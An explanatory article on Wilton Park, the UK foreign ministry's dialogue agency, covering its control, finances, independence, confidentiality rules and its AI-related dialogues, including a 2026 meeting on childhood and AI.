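# Wilton Park and its dialogues on AI safety and governance

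## What Wilton Park is, who controls it and who pays for it

Wilton Park is an agency of the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), the UK's foreign ministry. It runs private meetings on international policy, which it calls dialogues. These are invitation-only and usually residential, last one to three days, and mostly take place at Wiston House, a sixteenth-century manor in West Sussex. Diplomats, civil servants, academics, company staff and campaigners attend to discuss nuclear weapons, sovereign debt, public health and, in recent years, the governance of artificial intelligence. More than 3,000 people took part in the year to March 2026, according to Wilton Park's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026).

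A foreign ministry has a practical reason to own such a place. Officials who would state and defend a position in a formal negotiation can try out an idea or admit a doubt in a country house, with no text to agree and a rule against attributing remarks. The host also gains contacts and reputation. The FCDO's *Wilton Park Executive Agency framework document 2025* (2025), which governs the agency, describes Wilton Park as an asset for "patient diplomacy", with a time horizon of 25 years.

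### From prisoners of war to an executive agency

The name Wilton Park comes from an estate near Beaconsfield, in Buckinghamshire, where Britain held German prisoners of war. Heinz Koeppler, a German-born historian who had settled in England, opened a centre there in 1946. *Conference to mark the 80th anniversary of Wilton Park* (Murphy, 2026) recounts how prisoners and leading British intellectuals discussed rebuilding Germany as a democracy. The centre later became a general forum on international affairs. It moved to Wiston House in 1951 and kept the old name.

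Wilton Park has been an executive agency since 1991 (UK government, *Wilton Park 2023 Public Body Review* terms of reference). An executive agency is a unit of a department with its own chief executive, accounts and annual report, but no separate legal identity. Wilton Park marked its 80th anniversary in August 2026 with a historians' conference. Wilton Park (2026) also reported that the King attended the close of a dialogue in Georgetown, Guyana, for the occasion.

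### The chain of control

The Foreign Secretary answers to Parliament for Wilton Park and delegates most routine business to a junior minister. Under the framework document, the Foreign Secretary appoints the chair and the non-executive board members, approves the agency's strategy and annual plan, and decides its financial settlement. The responsible minister appoints the chief executive on an extendable three-year contract.

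Gisela Stuart, a member of the House of Lords and First Civil Service Commissioner, chairs the board. Tom Cargill has been chief executive since January 2021 and began a second three-year contract in January 2024. The board's terms of reference (Wilton Park, 2025), updated in December 2025, list the other members as four outside non-executives and Will Gelling, the FCDO's Strategy Director. The board normally meets four times a year. Officials from the Ministry of Defence and the Department for Business and Trade attend as observers. A separate advisory council, whose members include a public policy director at Google, advises on the programme but has no power over it.

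Gelling's position matters beyond the board seat because the Strategy Director usually acts as the FCDO's "senior responsible officer" for the agency, advising ministers on its direction and appraising the chief executive's performance. Day to day, Cargill reports to Stuart. Because the chief executive is personally accountable for the public money, they should refuse anything the board wants that they consider improper or poor value. A minister who sides with the board can then issue a direction, but none did so in 2025/26.

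The FCDO's control extends to Wilton Park's programme as well as its budget. The agency's managers must consult FCDO directorates and embassies and propose events "closely aligned" with the government's foreign policy. The FCDO also has a right of access to all Wilton Park records and staff "for any purpose". The clause makes no exception for records of dialogues, which is slightly at odds with the "absolute discretion" that the agency advertises.

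The FCDO also holds ultimate legal and financial responsibility for the lease on Wiston House, which ends in March 2027. In June 2026 the agency was negotiating with the landlord to stay. Cargill's current contract ends two months before the lease, and the framework document and the agency's status are both due for review in 2027, so the FCDO will have to make decisions on all of these within about a year.

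### The money

The agency has several sources of income, some more restricted than others. The core grant is the least restricted, and Wilton Park may spend it on any events in line with FCDO priorities. A second allocation is Official Development Assistance (ODA), which the agency may spend only on work that benefits developing countries. Nearly everything else is payment for a particular dialogue, from either an FCDO department or an outside partner such as another ministry, a foreign government, a foundation or a company.

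The figures below are in thousands of pounds and come from the 2025/26 accounts and from Wilton Park's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* (2025) and *Annual Report and Accounts 2023/24* (2024).

| | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCDO core grant | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| FCDO aid allocation (ODA) | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,155 |
| FCDO payments for particular dialogues | 2,862 | 3,215 | 3,639 |
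| Payments from other partners | 3,378 | 3,960 | 3,061 |
| Business membership fees | – | 45 | 195 |
| Commercial and other income | 248 | 204 | 455 |
| **Total income** | **8,388** | **9,324** | **9,005** |
| Cash surplus | 36 | 33 | 31 |
| Net expenditure in the audited accounts | 1,102 | 783 | 962 |
| Number of policy events | 69 | 70 | 65 |

(The text of the 2023/24 report gives total income as £8,347,000; the table in the same report, and the following year's, give £8,388,000.)

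Wilton Park's surplus and net expenditure figures cover the same years and differ mostly because of depreciation. In 2025/26 its costs exceeded its income by £962,000. Excluding £1,230,000 of non-cash costs and then subtracting the rent it actually paid gives a surplus of just over £30,000. The FCDO judges the agency on this cash figure, which must fall between a 1% loss and a 3% gain. "Breaking even" is therefore accurate only for running costs. The FCDO pays separately for capital works, which came to £761,000 in 2025/26.

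Partners outside the FCDO supplied 40% of Wilton Park's income in 2023/24, 42% in 2024/25 and 34% in 2025/26. Counting the FCDO departments that pay for particular dialogues as partners too raises the share to about three-quarters in each year.

The core grant covers under 6% of Wilton Park's income. At the 2025/26 average of £121,000 in revenue per event, it would pay for four dialogues. Wilton Park also employs the equivalent of about 80 full-time staff and rents a manor house, and it has to pay for both even when no events are running. Most of the rest of its income depends on someone being willing to pay for a meeting. Its 2023/24 report described most events as "demand-driven by our partners", although staff also develop their own topics and then look for funding. A subject that worries experts is therefore unlikely to get a dialogue unless someone will fund it, however important it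 is. Wilton Park also relies on repeat business, which gives it a reason to keep its funders content. Neither point is evidence that a funder has distorted any particular dialogue.

The FCDO, which owns Wilton Park, is also its biggest customer. Wilton Park puts the FCDO's share at 53% for 2025/26, but this excludes the core grant and the aid allocation. With both included, the FCDO provided 62% of all income, up from 56% the year before. Part of the rise came from a new FCDO Priorities Fund, which supported 27 of the 65 events in its first year. FCDO departments and embassies apply to the fund for dialogues that match the Foreign Secretary's priorities.

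The share of revenue from outside government has fallen from 41% in 2022/23 to 35%, 32% and then 24%, against a target of 35%. The agency attributes the latest shortfall to the new fund, but that can only be part of the explanation. Most of the fund's £1.77 million replaced other FCDO money, which fell by £1.35 million. Revenue from outside government also fell, by roughly £0.8 million, so the agency lost outside business or failed to replace it.

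Wilton Park's dependence on Whitehall can also disrupt its programme. It blamed its thin programme in the first half of 2025/26 on the change of government, which had shifted priorities and delayed departments' budgets.

Judging by its 2025/26 accounts, Wilton Park depends far more on ministries than on AI developers for its income. Meta, BP, BAE Systems, Lockheed Martin and some thirty others belong to the Global Impact Group, a membership scheme for businesses and other organisations that began in January 2025. Their fees made up 2% of income that year. Companies can also pay for individual dialogues, so the corporate share may be higher. Organisations that paid for work in 2025/26 included the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry in charge of AI policy, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that studies extreme risks.

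### The 2023 Public Body Review

The government last reviewed Wilton Park in 2023, when the FCDO put it forward for a Cabinet Office programme of public body reviews. Ministers told Parliament that the review would consider whether the agency could deliver its mandate "more effectively and efficiently" (Hansard, 2023). Lorraine Wilkinson, an official at HM Revenue & Customs, the tax authority, led the review from 27 June to 11 August 2023, according to the UK government's *Wilton Park Public Body Review 2023* (2024). Wilkinson was therefore independent of the FCDO but still worked for the government.

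The UK government's *An Independent Review of Wilton Park* (2023) was mostly favourable. It found that stakeholders valued the agency's ability to bring mid-level and senior policymakers together in person for long conversations, but said this was not enough on its own and that Wilton Park should demonstrate "discrete and tangible impacts". It also found that commercial income was well below its 2018/19 level of £891,000, and judged that the agency could do its job somewhere other than Wiston House.

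The most quoted of the 32 recommendations is that the FCDO should "continue to cap" core funding at £500,000 a year in the medium term, keeping a limit that already existed. The team also proposed that Wilton Park find core funding from other departments, aim for 60% occupancy of the house by 2025 and adopt a clearer commercial model. Together, these changes would make the agency more self-supporting.

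Other recommendations dealt with how earning that money might affect the agency. Wilkinson's team asked the board to agree, by March 2024, one policy on money from foreign governments and militaries and another on private money, which suggests that the existing rules fell short. Each policy was to include criteria for accepting partners and a way of handling risks to reputation. To guard against the agency drifting towards its funders' priorities, the team also wanted the FCDO to play a bigger part in setting its annual priorities, with ministers explicitly agreeing the final plan.

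Ministers published the review and their response on 16 January 2024. The UK government's *HMG’s Response to the Public Body Review of Wilton Park 2023* called the agency a "key strategic asset". In their statement to Parliament, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament (2024), ministers welcomed recommendations that would sharpen Wilton Park's "strategic alignment" with government objectives "while safeguarding its independence", but did not explain how the agency would do both.

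The results since then are mixed. The core grant has stayed at £500,000, and the latest spending review fixes it at that level for three more years. The agency hired staff to raise funds and measure impact, and in May 2024 it began surveying participants up to two years after an event. Occupancy was 42% in 2025/26, well below 60%. Commercial income recovered to £455,000, but £288,000 of that came from the FCDO.

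### How far the claim to independence holds

In its 2024/25 report Wilton Park described itself as "operating within government yet maintaining intellectual independence". A year later it dropped the word "intellectual" from the equivalent sentence. Its strategy to 2030 uses the phrase "operationally independent", alongside a commitment to support FCDO priorities and to work with partners where this fits or benefits UK policy. Operational independence is a narrower claim, since an agency can run its own meetings without choosing its own political aims.

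Wilton Park's *Fundraising Policy Guidelines* give the agency's fullest case for calling itself autonomous. They cite its arm's-length status, its wide range of funders, and the impartiality of its programme directors, who design and lead the dialogues.

The first ground, its arm's-length status, is weak because Wilton Park has no legal existence apart from the FCDO, and ministers appoint its leaders and approve its plans. "Arm's length" is an administrative category here and implies little real distance from the FCDO. The second ground, its range of funders, was stronger a few years ago than it is now. Having many funders protects an organisation when it can survive losing any one of them, but Wilton Park could not survive losing the FCDO.

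Wilton Park's programme directors take the final decisions on a dialogue's design, and the agency keeps responsibility for what it publishes. It may turn down a funder without giving a reason. Its own rules also bar it from advancing commercial interests or promising access to decision-makers in return for money. A company or foreign ministry that pays for a dialogue agrees the objectives with Wilton Park at the outset, but under these rules its payment does not give it control over the result.

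None of this protects the agency from its owner's influence. Under the same guidelines, Wilton Park's events may "in no way" undermine or contradict an established policy or position of the UK government. The guidelines also allow discussion of issues that "may or may not align fully" with policy. The two rules are compatible if the prohibition covers the event and its outputs but leaves individual guests free to disagree, which seems the most sensible reading. The programme offers some support for it. In May 2023, for example, officials from the UK, which frequently uses sanctions, and six other governments met humanitarian experts at Wilton Park to discuss a draft code of conduct for limiting the harm that sanctions do to civilians.

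Participants can therefore criticise British policy at Wilton Park, but the institution itself is much less independent and cannot organise a dialogue to oppose that policy. On a subject such as AI, where the government has regulatory plans and an industry to promote, a published report that contains no opposition to government policy is not evidence that the participants agreed with it.

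## How a dialogue runs, from proposal to published report

A Wilton Park report is the product of a mostly private process. A partner proposes a subject, a programme director designs the meeting and invites the guests, the guests talk for up to three days, and a rapporteur writes a summary. There is enough public material to follow one dialogue, "Childhood in the age of Artificial Intelligence" (WP3704), through every stage. It ran from 20 to 22 April 2026. Wilton Park organised it with a charity, the National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children (NSPCC), and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, also supported it.

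### Proposal, design and invitations

Many dialogues begin with a short proposal that a prospective partner submits through Wilton Park's website. Once the objectives are settled, Wilton Park sets a price based on the number of guests, the length of the event, the venue, flights and interpretation. It says this price covers chairing, the report, accommodation and meals. If one partner cannot pay for everything, Wilton Park looks for co-sponsors.

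A contract then sets the terms. Wilton Park's *Event Funding Agreement* (2024) with the environment department required the department to pay a fifth of the money on signing and made it liable for any overspend. It also gave Wilton Park sole ownership of any report, including one the two wrote together.

The government announced the childhood dialogue three months ahead, on 15 January 2026, when Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in a written answer that the government would support a "summit" at Wilton Park on AI and childhood (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The published report includes neither the dialogue's cost nor the name of the partner that first proposed it.

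The programme director turns the proposal into an agenda and a guest list. For WP3704 this was Samuel Godsland, according to Wilton Park's event page, *Childhood in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026). Wilton Park's *Senior Programme Director*, a job advert from November 2026, describes a role that includes both getting "the right people in the room" and securing money from partners. These duties can conflict, because a director who wants to invite a funder's sharpest critic also has to keep the funder happy.

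How much a partner decides varies from one event to another. At one extreme, under a Wilton Park contract for a March 2023 conference on rebuilding Ukraine, the Department for International Trade was to draw up the list of 150 participants from its own contacts, develop the programme jointly with Wilton Park and write the report itself. The contract shows that Wilton Park will let a partner choose the participants and write the report, though this was a trade event three times the usual size and so a poor guide to an ordinary dialogue. Partners can also help with a report that someone else writes. In *Conclusion seizing AI's public sector opportunity through collaboration*, Persons credits a Google employee as a collaborator on the report of a May 2026 dialogue.

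Wilton Park usually limits attendance to about 50 people. When a member of the House of Lords asked who would attend the childhood dialogue, the government listed only categories: civil society, industry, government and representatives of young people (reply dated 8 April, on Parallel Parliament). The report published after the dialogue adds regulators and specifies "major tech companies", but does not name the companies or give the number of guests.

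### The meeting

A day usually has no more than four sessions of 90 minutes. Two or three speakers talk for up to ten minutes each, which leaves about an hour for discussion. Wilton Park's *Event format and guidelines* asks speakers to skip the basic facts and the official line and offer something provocative, and it asks everyone to speak from their own experience instead of stating an institution's position. Wilton Park discourages slides. The conference table seats about 40, with more chairs around the edge of the room. The programme leaves time for informal conversation, and Wiston House has 45 bedrooms, so most guests can stay the night and continue their discussions over dinner.

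In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, opened the event, and young people designed and led the first session. Some other participants are publicly known because they spoke on camera. Wilton Park's video playlist features Chris Sherwood, chief executive of the NSPCC; Malia Dayus, an NSPCC youth ambassador; and Antony Walker, deputy chief executive of the industry association techUK.

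### Non-attribution and the Chatham House Rule

All discussion at Wilton Park is "non-attributable". The guidelines say that no speaker or participant should be quoted, or have their "identity or institutional affiliation" revealed "either directly or indirectly", without their "express permission". If a speaker chooses to go on the record, the chair announces it at the start of the session, but the discussion that follows is still non-attributable. Guests may not record sessions without permission or post from the room while a session is running.

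The better-known Chatham House Rule, which the London think tank of that name devised in 1927, lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or anyone else present. The two rules have the same purpose and differ mainly over quotation. The Chatham House Rule allows guests to publish a speaker's exact words and credit them to "a participant". Wilton Park's rule, read literally, forbids this without the speaker's consent. The agency may apply its rule less strictly in practice, since its report on the childhood dialogue quotes an unnamed young participant, though that person may have consented.

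Neither rule is the same as "off the record", which journalists often take to mean that they cannot publish the information at all. Wilton Park's page for prospective partners still used that phrase in November 2025 but had dropped it by August 2026, which brought the page into line with the guidelines.

The protection is also a convention, and the law limits it. Wilton Park is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, and its 2024 contract includes a warning that it may have to disclose information without the funder's consent. A request might not reveal much about what individuals said, because Wilton Park does not normally record the sessions. Speakers' presentations go onto a portal that only participants can open.

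### What participants discussed in April 2026

Wilton Park's *Childhood in the age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of the dialogue, describes harms that children already face. Offenders use AI to make sexual abuse images, and participants feared that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, would help to spread them. Children ask chatbots for mental-health support and may get harmful guidance. Young women fear "nudifying" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and some are staying out of politics. Participants also discussed emotional dependence, weaker critical thinking and students who consider their degrees worthless in a job market that AI is changing. The report's only figure for these harms is a 200% increase in counselling sessions about AI at Childline, the NSPCC's helpline. It gives neither the period nor the number of sessions, so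 the increase could involve dozens of children or thousands.

The main disagreement was over regulation. Some participants wanted binding rules urgently because they doubted that voluntary commitments would survive commercial competition. Others worried that regulation would stifle innovation and drive companies overseas. The Online Safety Act, the UK's main law on harmful online content, took four years to pass, which is a long time in AI. A faster process, however, would give Parliament less time for scrutiny.

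Participants also discussed how far the law should penalise unsafe use by children and how far it should make companies responsible for their products. Young people said that many harms came from design choices that platforms could have avoided. Many participants wanted companies to build in safety from the start, although companies may not want to share information at the design stage, and some harms appear only after release. Some participants were optimistic about market incentives because a company can profit from a reputation for protecting children. But firms that sell safety tools compete with platforms that rely on advertising.

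The young people were much less trusting than the technology companies. They said that consultation often felt tokenistic and that organisers kept inviting the same people. The second complaint may apply to this dialogue too, since at least one young participant was already an ambassador for one of its partners.

### The report and its disclaimer

Wilton Park published the report in July 2026 under the name of Alison Dunn. It contains 28 suggestions in three thematic lists, from safety tests before young people can use an AI product to an annual "healthy AI week" in schools. A separate summary has eight. The four proposed next steps are:

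- a set of UK principles for developing and applying AI in relation to children
- a nationwide, representative youth forum
- a youth AI safety institute
- further conversation among the stakeholders.

A standard disclaimer follows, describing Wilton Park's reports as brief summaries that reflect "rapporteurs' personal interpretations of the proceedings". They are not institutional policy and do not necessarily represent the rapporteur's own views. Any recommendations are "for participants" and are not a statement of policy for Wilton Park, the FCDO or the government. The web version, in *Next Steps* (Dunn, 2026), adds "any participating governments" to that list.

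The rapporteur can interpret the discussion, deciding what participants meant and which points mattered, without endorsing their views, so the disclaimer is consistent even though it sounds contradictory. Nobody has to defend the report, because the participants did not negotiate it as diplomats negotiate a communiqué, and no institution adopts it.

A reader of the report can reasonably infer that somebody raised a point, that the rapporteur thought it worth recording, and that Wilton Park was willing to publish it within its rule against contradicting government policy. The reader cannot tell who made the point or how many people agreed. "Some participants" could be two or twenty, and a sentence beginning "participants felt" might be based on a single remark that nobody challenged.

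For example, the first suggestion in the governance list is to "Implement binding and urgent regulation on AI". The summary's eight suggestions replace this with a "multi-layered approach to governance and regulation", and the next steps mention only principles. An outsider cannot tell whether the demand had few supporters or the drafters softened it.

The proposed institute also differs from one list to another. It is a body to set global standards in the summary, a research institute on AI and childhood in the thematic lists, and a youth AI safety institute in the next steps. These could be one idea or three separate ones, so anyone who cites the report as a call for a particular institution is probably reading too much into it.

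Omissions are even harder to interpret. The page advertising the event referred to "the advent of Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The report's introduction reuses much of that page, but artificial general intelligence appears nowhere in the report. Participants may never have discussed it, or the rapporteur may have left it out.

### Briefing notes and follow-up

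Wilton Park produces other written work besides the public report. On 14 September 2026 Tom Cargill, the chief executive, published the "Wilton Park Signal", a summary of themes from that quarter's dialogues. Cargill said that Wilton Park shares its own insights with "trusted colleagues and partners" in short briefing notes that are "usually private and limited in circulation". The Signal's three themes were trust, early action and governance by broad coalitions, the last of which Cargill illustrated with the childhood dialogue.

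These notes contain the agency's own analysis, whereas the published reports contain a rapporteur's interpretation, which the agency disclaims. Some partners therefore receive the agency's view of events, which the public and possibly other participants do not see. The Signal is too general to cause much concern, but the chief executive chose to publish it, so it is not a reliable guide to what the private notes contain.

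Ministers had raised expectations of results. Shortly before the dialogue, Kendall told young people that their views would "shape what happens next", according to GB News' *Labour urges more young people to have say in online safety*, although this was an appeal for responses to a wider government consultation. On 22 May, before the report came out, Narayan told Parliament that the event had "reinforced the need to involve them in future policy development". In the answer, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, Narayan did not commit to principles, a forum or an institute.

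The dialogue could more plausibly have influenced a law that Lisa Nandy, the Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, promised on 8 September. The law would require major technology platforms to build protections into devices to stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images, as Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) records. The Wilton Park report had also suggested safety measures on devices and wider use of software that blocks harmful material. But Nandy traced the policy to a government action plan of December 2025, four months before the dialogue, and did not mention Wilton Park. At most, the dialogue may have added support for something the government already wanted to do.

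None of the three specific proposals appears in Narayan's answer or Nandy's statement. Responsibilities in Whitehall had also changed. Nandy's department was now responsible for online safety, and by October Narayan was speaking for the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (heading of Narayan 2026, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). By the autumn, it may have been difficult to hold anyone to any informal understanding that participants had reached with DSIT in April.

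### The case for and against closed dialogues

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is a detailed guide to running private meetings on AI. It covers a narrower kind of event, in which mostly technical experts from the United States, China and perhaps elsewhere, none of them representing a government, would discuss catastrophic risks from AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

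Their main argument for confidentiality is that people speak more freely when nobody can quote them. They add that a good proposal has a better chance if opponents cannot dismiss it because of who suggested it, and that keeping the guest list private can protect people who would face political attack for attending. But they accept that confidentiality can reduce accountability "in significant and harmful ways", and that anonymous guests gain no public credit for working on safety. They favour non-attribution for their own kind of dialogue but think it may do more harm than good elsewhere, for example in meetings between governments.

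Guest and colleagues also give a counter-example from 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar, California, to agree safety rules for research that combined DNA from different sources. Paul Berg, the main organiser, believed that inviting journalists made the recommendations more legitimate, because nobody could dismiss them as the work of a secretive group. Guest and colleagues think this benefit usually matters less than frankness, but should carry more weight where a dialogue needs broad public legitimacy.

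These are judgements from experience and analogy. The paper draws on three earlier series of meetings, two handbooks on unofficial diplomacy and its authors' knowledge of AI governance. It does not measure whether closed meetings produce better policy than open ones. Wilton Park differs from the paper's model because serving officials attend in a personal capacity alongside outsiders. Diplomats call this "track 1.5", and the paper describes the literature on it as thinner.

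Wilton Park offers the comfortable venue, shared meals, small working groups, active facilitation and published summary that they recommend. It does worse on neutrality. They advise choosing neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland for Americans and Chinese, but the British foreign ministry runs Wilton Park, which makes it an awkward place for a dialogue between China and an ally of Britain. They also advise choosing funders without a stake in the dispute. The Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides in the Cold War, seem to have lost credibility in the United States because a major donor appeared sympathetic to communism.

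The childhood dialogue needed some neutrality between the government, the companies and the campaigners, though not between countries. DSIT was both a partner in the event and a target of its recommendations. The case for secrecy was weaker than for the meetings that Guest and colleagues had in mind, because participants did not risk being accused of treachery for discussing chatbots with the NSPCC. A company employee might well be franker about a product's faults in private, but the families whom any new rules would affect have an interest in knowing which companies had two days with the officials who write the rules.

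Guest and colleagues suggest a compromise that would suit this case: naming the participants who have no reason to stay anonymous and stating publicly that the list is incomplete. Wilton Park's rule allows this if each person named gives permission. A list of the organisations present would not reveal who said what, but it would let readers judge whose views the phrase "some participants" might cover.

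## Dialogues on AI strategy, the 2023 AI Safety Summit and weapons

The childhood dialogue is better documented in public than most of Wilton Park's AI meetings. The agency was discussing AI by October 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, but the only public record of some early dialogues is an advertisement or a title in a list. These gaps matter most for the autumn of 2023, when the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit, because a foreign ministry's conference centre is an obvious place to prepare for such a summit.

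### Before frontier AI

In an early project, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank on defence and security, ran a series of workshops with Wilton Park on the UK's future AI strategy. According to RUSI's *UK Government’s Future UK AI Strategy*, the workshops brought together senior officials from across Whitehall. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, supported the project, as did the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body that advised on data and AI.

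The workshops were meant to make AI policy more coherent across departments. Officials developing or introducing AI in different policy areas would compare what they had learned and consider how to merge the government's various AI guidance into a single strategy for the whole public sector. Another question was how the UK could adopt AI in ways that made the country more resilient and helped keep the Euro-Atlantic region secure. This is a less common concern for a public-sector strategy, but it fits the interests of RUSI and GCHQ.

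RUSI doesn't give dates or findings for the workshops, but it mentions that the government had announced a plan, due that year, to make the UK a global centre for responsible AI. This matches the National AI Strategy, which ministers announced in March 2021 and published in September, so the workshops probably took place in 2020 or early 2021. RUSI considers the series "likely to have played a part in the timing and formulation" of the plan. That is plausible given who attended, but RUSI offers no evidence for it, and officials could instead have attended because they already knew a strategy was coming.

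The details of a dialogue with India are even less clear. Wilton Park's *UK & India towards a digital future* advertises a meeting on AI, with a focus on healthcare, for officials, companies, educators and campaigners from both countries. The partners were the British High Commission in New Delhi, the Indian technology company Infosys and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The organisers thought both countries were far behind the United States and China in investment and pace of innovation. They wanted to discuss research, ethics, governance and a shortage of skilled staff that the industry's male dominance was making worse.

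The dialogue's number, WP2024, is a serial number, not a year. The only clue to the advertisement's date is its mention of the FCDO, which did not exist before September 2020. The advertisement uses the future tense throughout and has no report attached, so it is evidence of what the partners planned, but not of whether the meeting took place or what anyone concluded about AI in healthcare.

Another health meeting, held virtually on 19 October 2020, did produce a report. Wilton Park held it for a commission on health in a digital world that the *Lancet*, a medical journal, and the *Financial Times* had set up. Wilton Park's two-page *Equitable health futures in AI* (2021) criticises the common assumption that AI is neutral and free from human error, which it says overlooks the politics of science and the interests of the people who shape the data. Wilton Park also describes a dialogue on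 using AI and big data to prepare for pandemics. It covered how companies and civil society could develop tools together and the danger that only a few wealthy countries would get them.

Less information is available on cyber security. Wilton Park lists a virtual series that included a session on recovering from "catastrophic events", but gives only the title.

Most of these meetings were about adopting AI well and sharing its benefits fairly. None of the published descriptions cover the risk of very capable general-purpose models causing a catastrophe, which was the main subject of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park.

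### Did Wilton Park have a part in the AI Safety Summit?

There is no documented Wilton Park dialogue on the AI Safety Summit. The UK hosted the summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Governments including the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on those risks. The UK and its partners also announced funding for AI in developing countries.

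Wilton Park's 2023/24 annual report, where any contribution to the 2023 AI Safety Summit would be expected to appear, lists 53 events by title. None is about AI safety, frontier AI or the summit. The summit is not mentioned in the forewords by the chair and the chief executive, or in the 19-page account of the year's activities. DSIT, which led on the summit, is not among the organisations listed as commissioning work that year, although the Ministry of Defence, the tax authority and the health department are.

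Wilton Park does this sort of preparatory work and acknowledges it publicly when it can. In the same year, it held meetings ahead of the second Global Refugee Forum, the third Summit for Democracy and a UN meeting on drug-resistant infections.

However, the list omits at least 16 of the 69 policy events that Wilton Park held. Some were "closed or offline" events, whose titles and details the agency withholds because the participants, partners or subject are sensitive. Not every omission is secret, since the same report describes a March 2024 conference on Africa's regional institutions that is missing from the list. A discussion between diplomats about which countries should come to Bletchley, or what they might sign, would suit a closed event. An FCDO department could have paid for it without being named, because the report does not identify the individual departments that bought dialogues.

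*AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's summary of its consultations, last updated on the eve of the summit, names six partners: techUK, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution, the Founders Forum, the Royal Society and the British Academy. Wilton Park is not among them, but the partners' job was to help the government hear "the widest range of domestic voices", such as British academics, charities and small businesses. Wilton Park specialises in international dialogue and would have been an odd choice for that job, so it would probably be missing from the list whether or not it was helping with the summit's diplomacy.

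The government separately describes its contacts with other countries, AI companies and bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, but does not say who organised them. Wilton Park could have hosted some of them, but embassies and DSIT could equally have handled them all.

A substantial role nevertheless seems unlikely. The summit was one of the government's most prominent diplomatic projects of 2023, and that summer the Public Body Review was pressing Wilton Park to demonstrate its impact. The agency therefore had strong reason to claim some credit, and could have done so in a sentence without revealing anything confidential. It may still have made a small or very sensitive contribution.

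Other organisations ran the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in October 2023, though it is easy to mistake for a Wilton Park meeting. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, convened it with two other scientists, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, to build a shared understanding of the risks and to inform talks between governments. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the research organisation FAR ran the event with the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Ditchley Foundation. Ditchley is a separate charity, but like Wilton Park it holds private policy conferences in an English country house, and the two have collaborated on a series about democracy.

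### What Wilton Park did discuss around the summit

In October 2023 Wilton Park brought British and South Korean experts together in Seoul for a dialogue on technology and economic security. They discussed joint work on semiconductors, AI, mobile networks, quantum technology and biotechnology, and how to carry out ideas from a 2022 dialogue at Wiston House. The meeting's timing, seven months before South Korea co-hosted the next AI summit, is probably a coincidence. The series had begun before the UK announced any AI summit, and Wilton Park describes it purely as cooperation between the two countries.

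The dialogue that discussed the summit most was held four weeks after it, from 29 November to 1 December 2023. Officials, companies, campaigners, international organisations and academics met to discuss how AI, biometrics and technologies that interact with the brain affect human rights. Wilton Park's report, *Human Rights and New and Emerging Technology* (2024), credits the summit with raising awareness of the need to steer AI towards human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

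According to the same report, participants identified discrimination and the many elections due in 2024 as immediate priorities, and were concerned about deepfakes, disinformation and restrictions on internet access. The rapporteur wrote that these threats could be overlooked because of "an excessive focus on catastrophic future risks", a criticism that readers could easily apply to Bletchley. Participants recommended that governments balance work on immediate and longer-term risks. According to the UK government, people at its own pre-summit events had already raised disinformation, bias and lost jobs, and had pointed out that such harms do not all depend on the most advanced models.

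Participants opposed creating new human rights for the age of AI. Negotiating them would take many years, and reopening agreed texts would give governments a chance to weaken commitments they dislike. Courts and UN bodies can instead apply current law to new technology. But a case may take years to reach an international body, so participants also wanted quicker tools, such as assessments of a product's effect on human rights before its release.

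When those assessments take several months, they do not fit a software company's development cycle, and they may produce recommendations that engineers cannot turn into design choices. Participants suggested trying faster methods, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. They also wanted companies to disclose more and regulators to handle complaints, partly because so many organisations contribute to an AI product that a victim may not know whom to hold liable.

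The participants said that human rights recommendations tend to be too general, but they addressed most of their own to "governments", "companies" or "all stakeholders". British diplomats cited one of these recommendations at the UN, in the UK government's statement *UN Human Rights Council 56* (2024), published that July. The recommendation was that governments, businesses and civil society map and prioritise specific risks to human rights. This is a definite but modest diplomatic use of a Wilton Park report. The government was citing a meeting at its own agency, and the statement did not commit anyone to map the risks.

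In May 2024, Wilton Park held a conference on AI in humanitarian work. Aid agencies faced record need with less money and hoped AI would help them deliver aid faster, but they worried about data protection, their own lack of expertise and interference by hostile actors. Wilton Park reports that participants discussed the need to collaborate, involve local people and evaluate results. The Seoul summit took place the same month, but Wilton Park does not connect the two events.

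### Autonomous weapons and the future of war

Wilton Park's security programme has dealt with AI both as a subject for arms control and as a source of military advantage. On arms control, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* advertises an invitation-only virtual conference with the UK's Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre on weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. Several states and campaign groups wanted a ban on these weapons, and a group of government experts was discussing them under a UN convention on conventional weapons.

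The UK believed that the group was most likely to agree on the role of human control, and promoted that approach in a working paper, "The Human Role in Autonomous Warfare". The conference was to develop the paper's arguments by examining what humans should do at each stage of a weapon's life, so it would have started from a British negotiating position. Supporters of a ban could have argued their case as guests, but the agenda covered how people should control these weapons, not whether anyone should have them. The advertisement is undated, but its reference to Her Majesty's Government places it before September 2022, and no report accompanies it.

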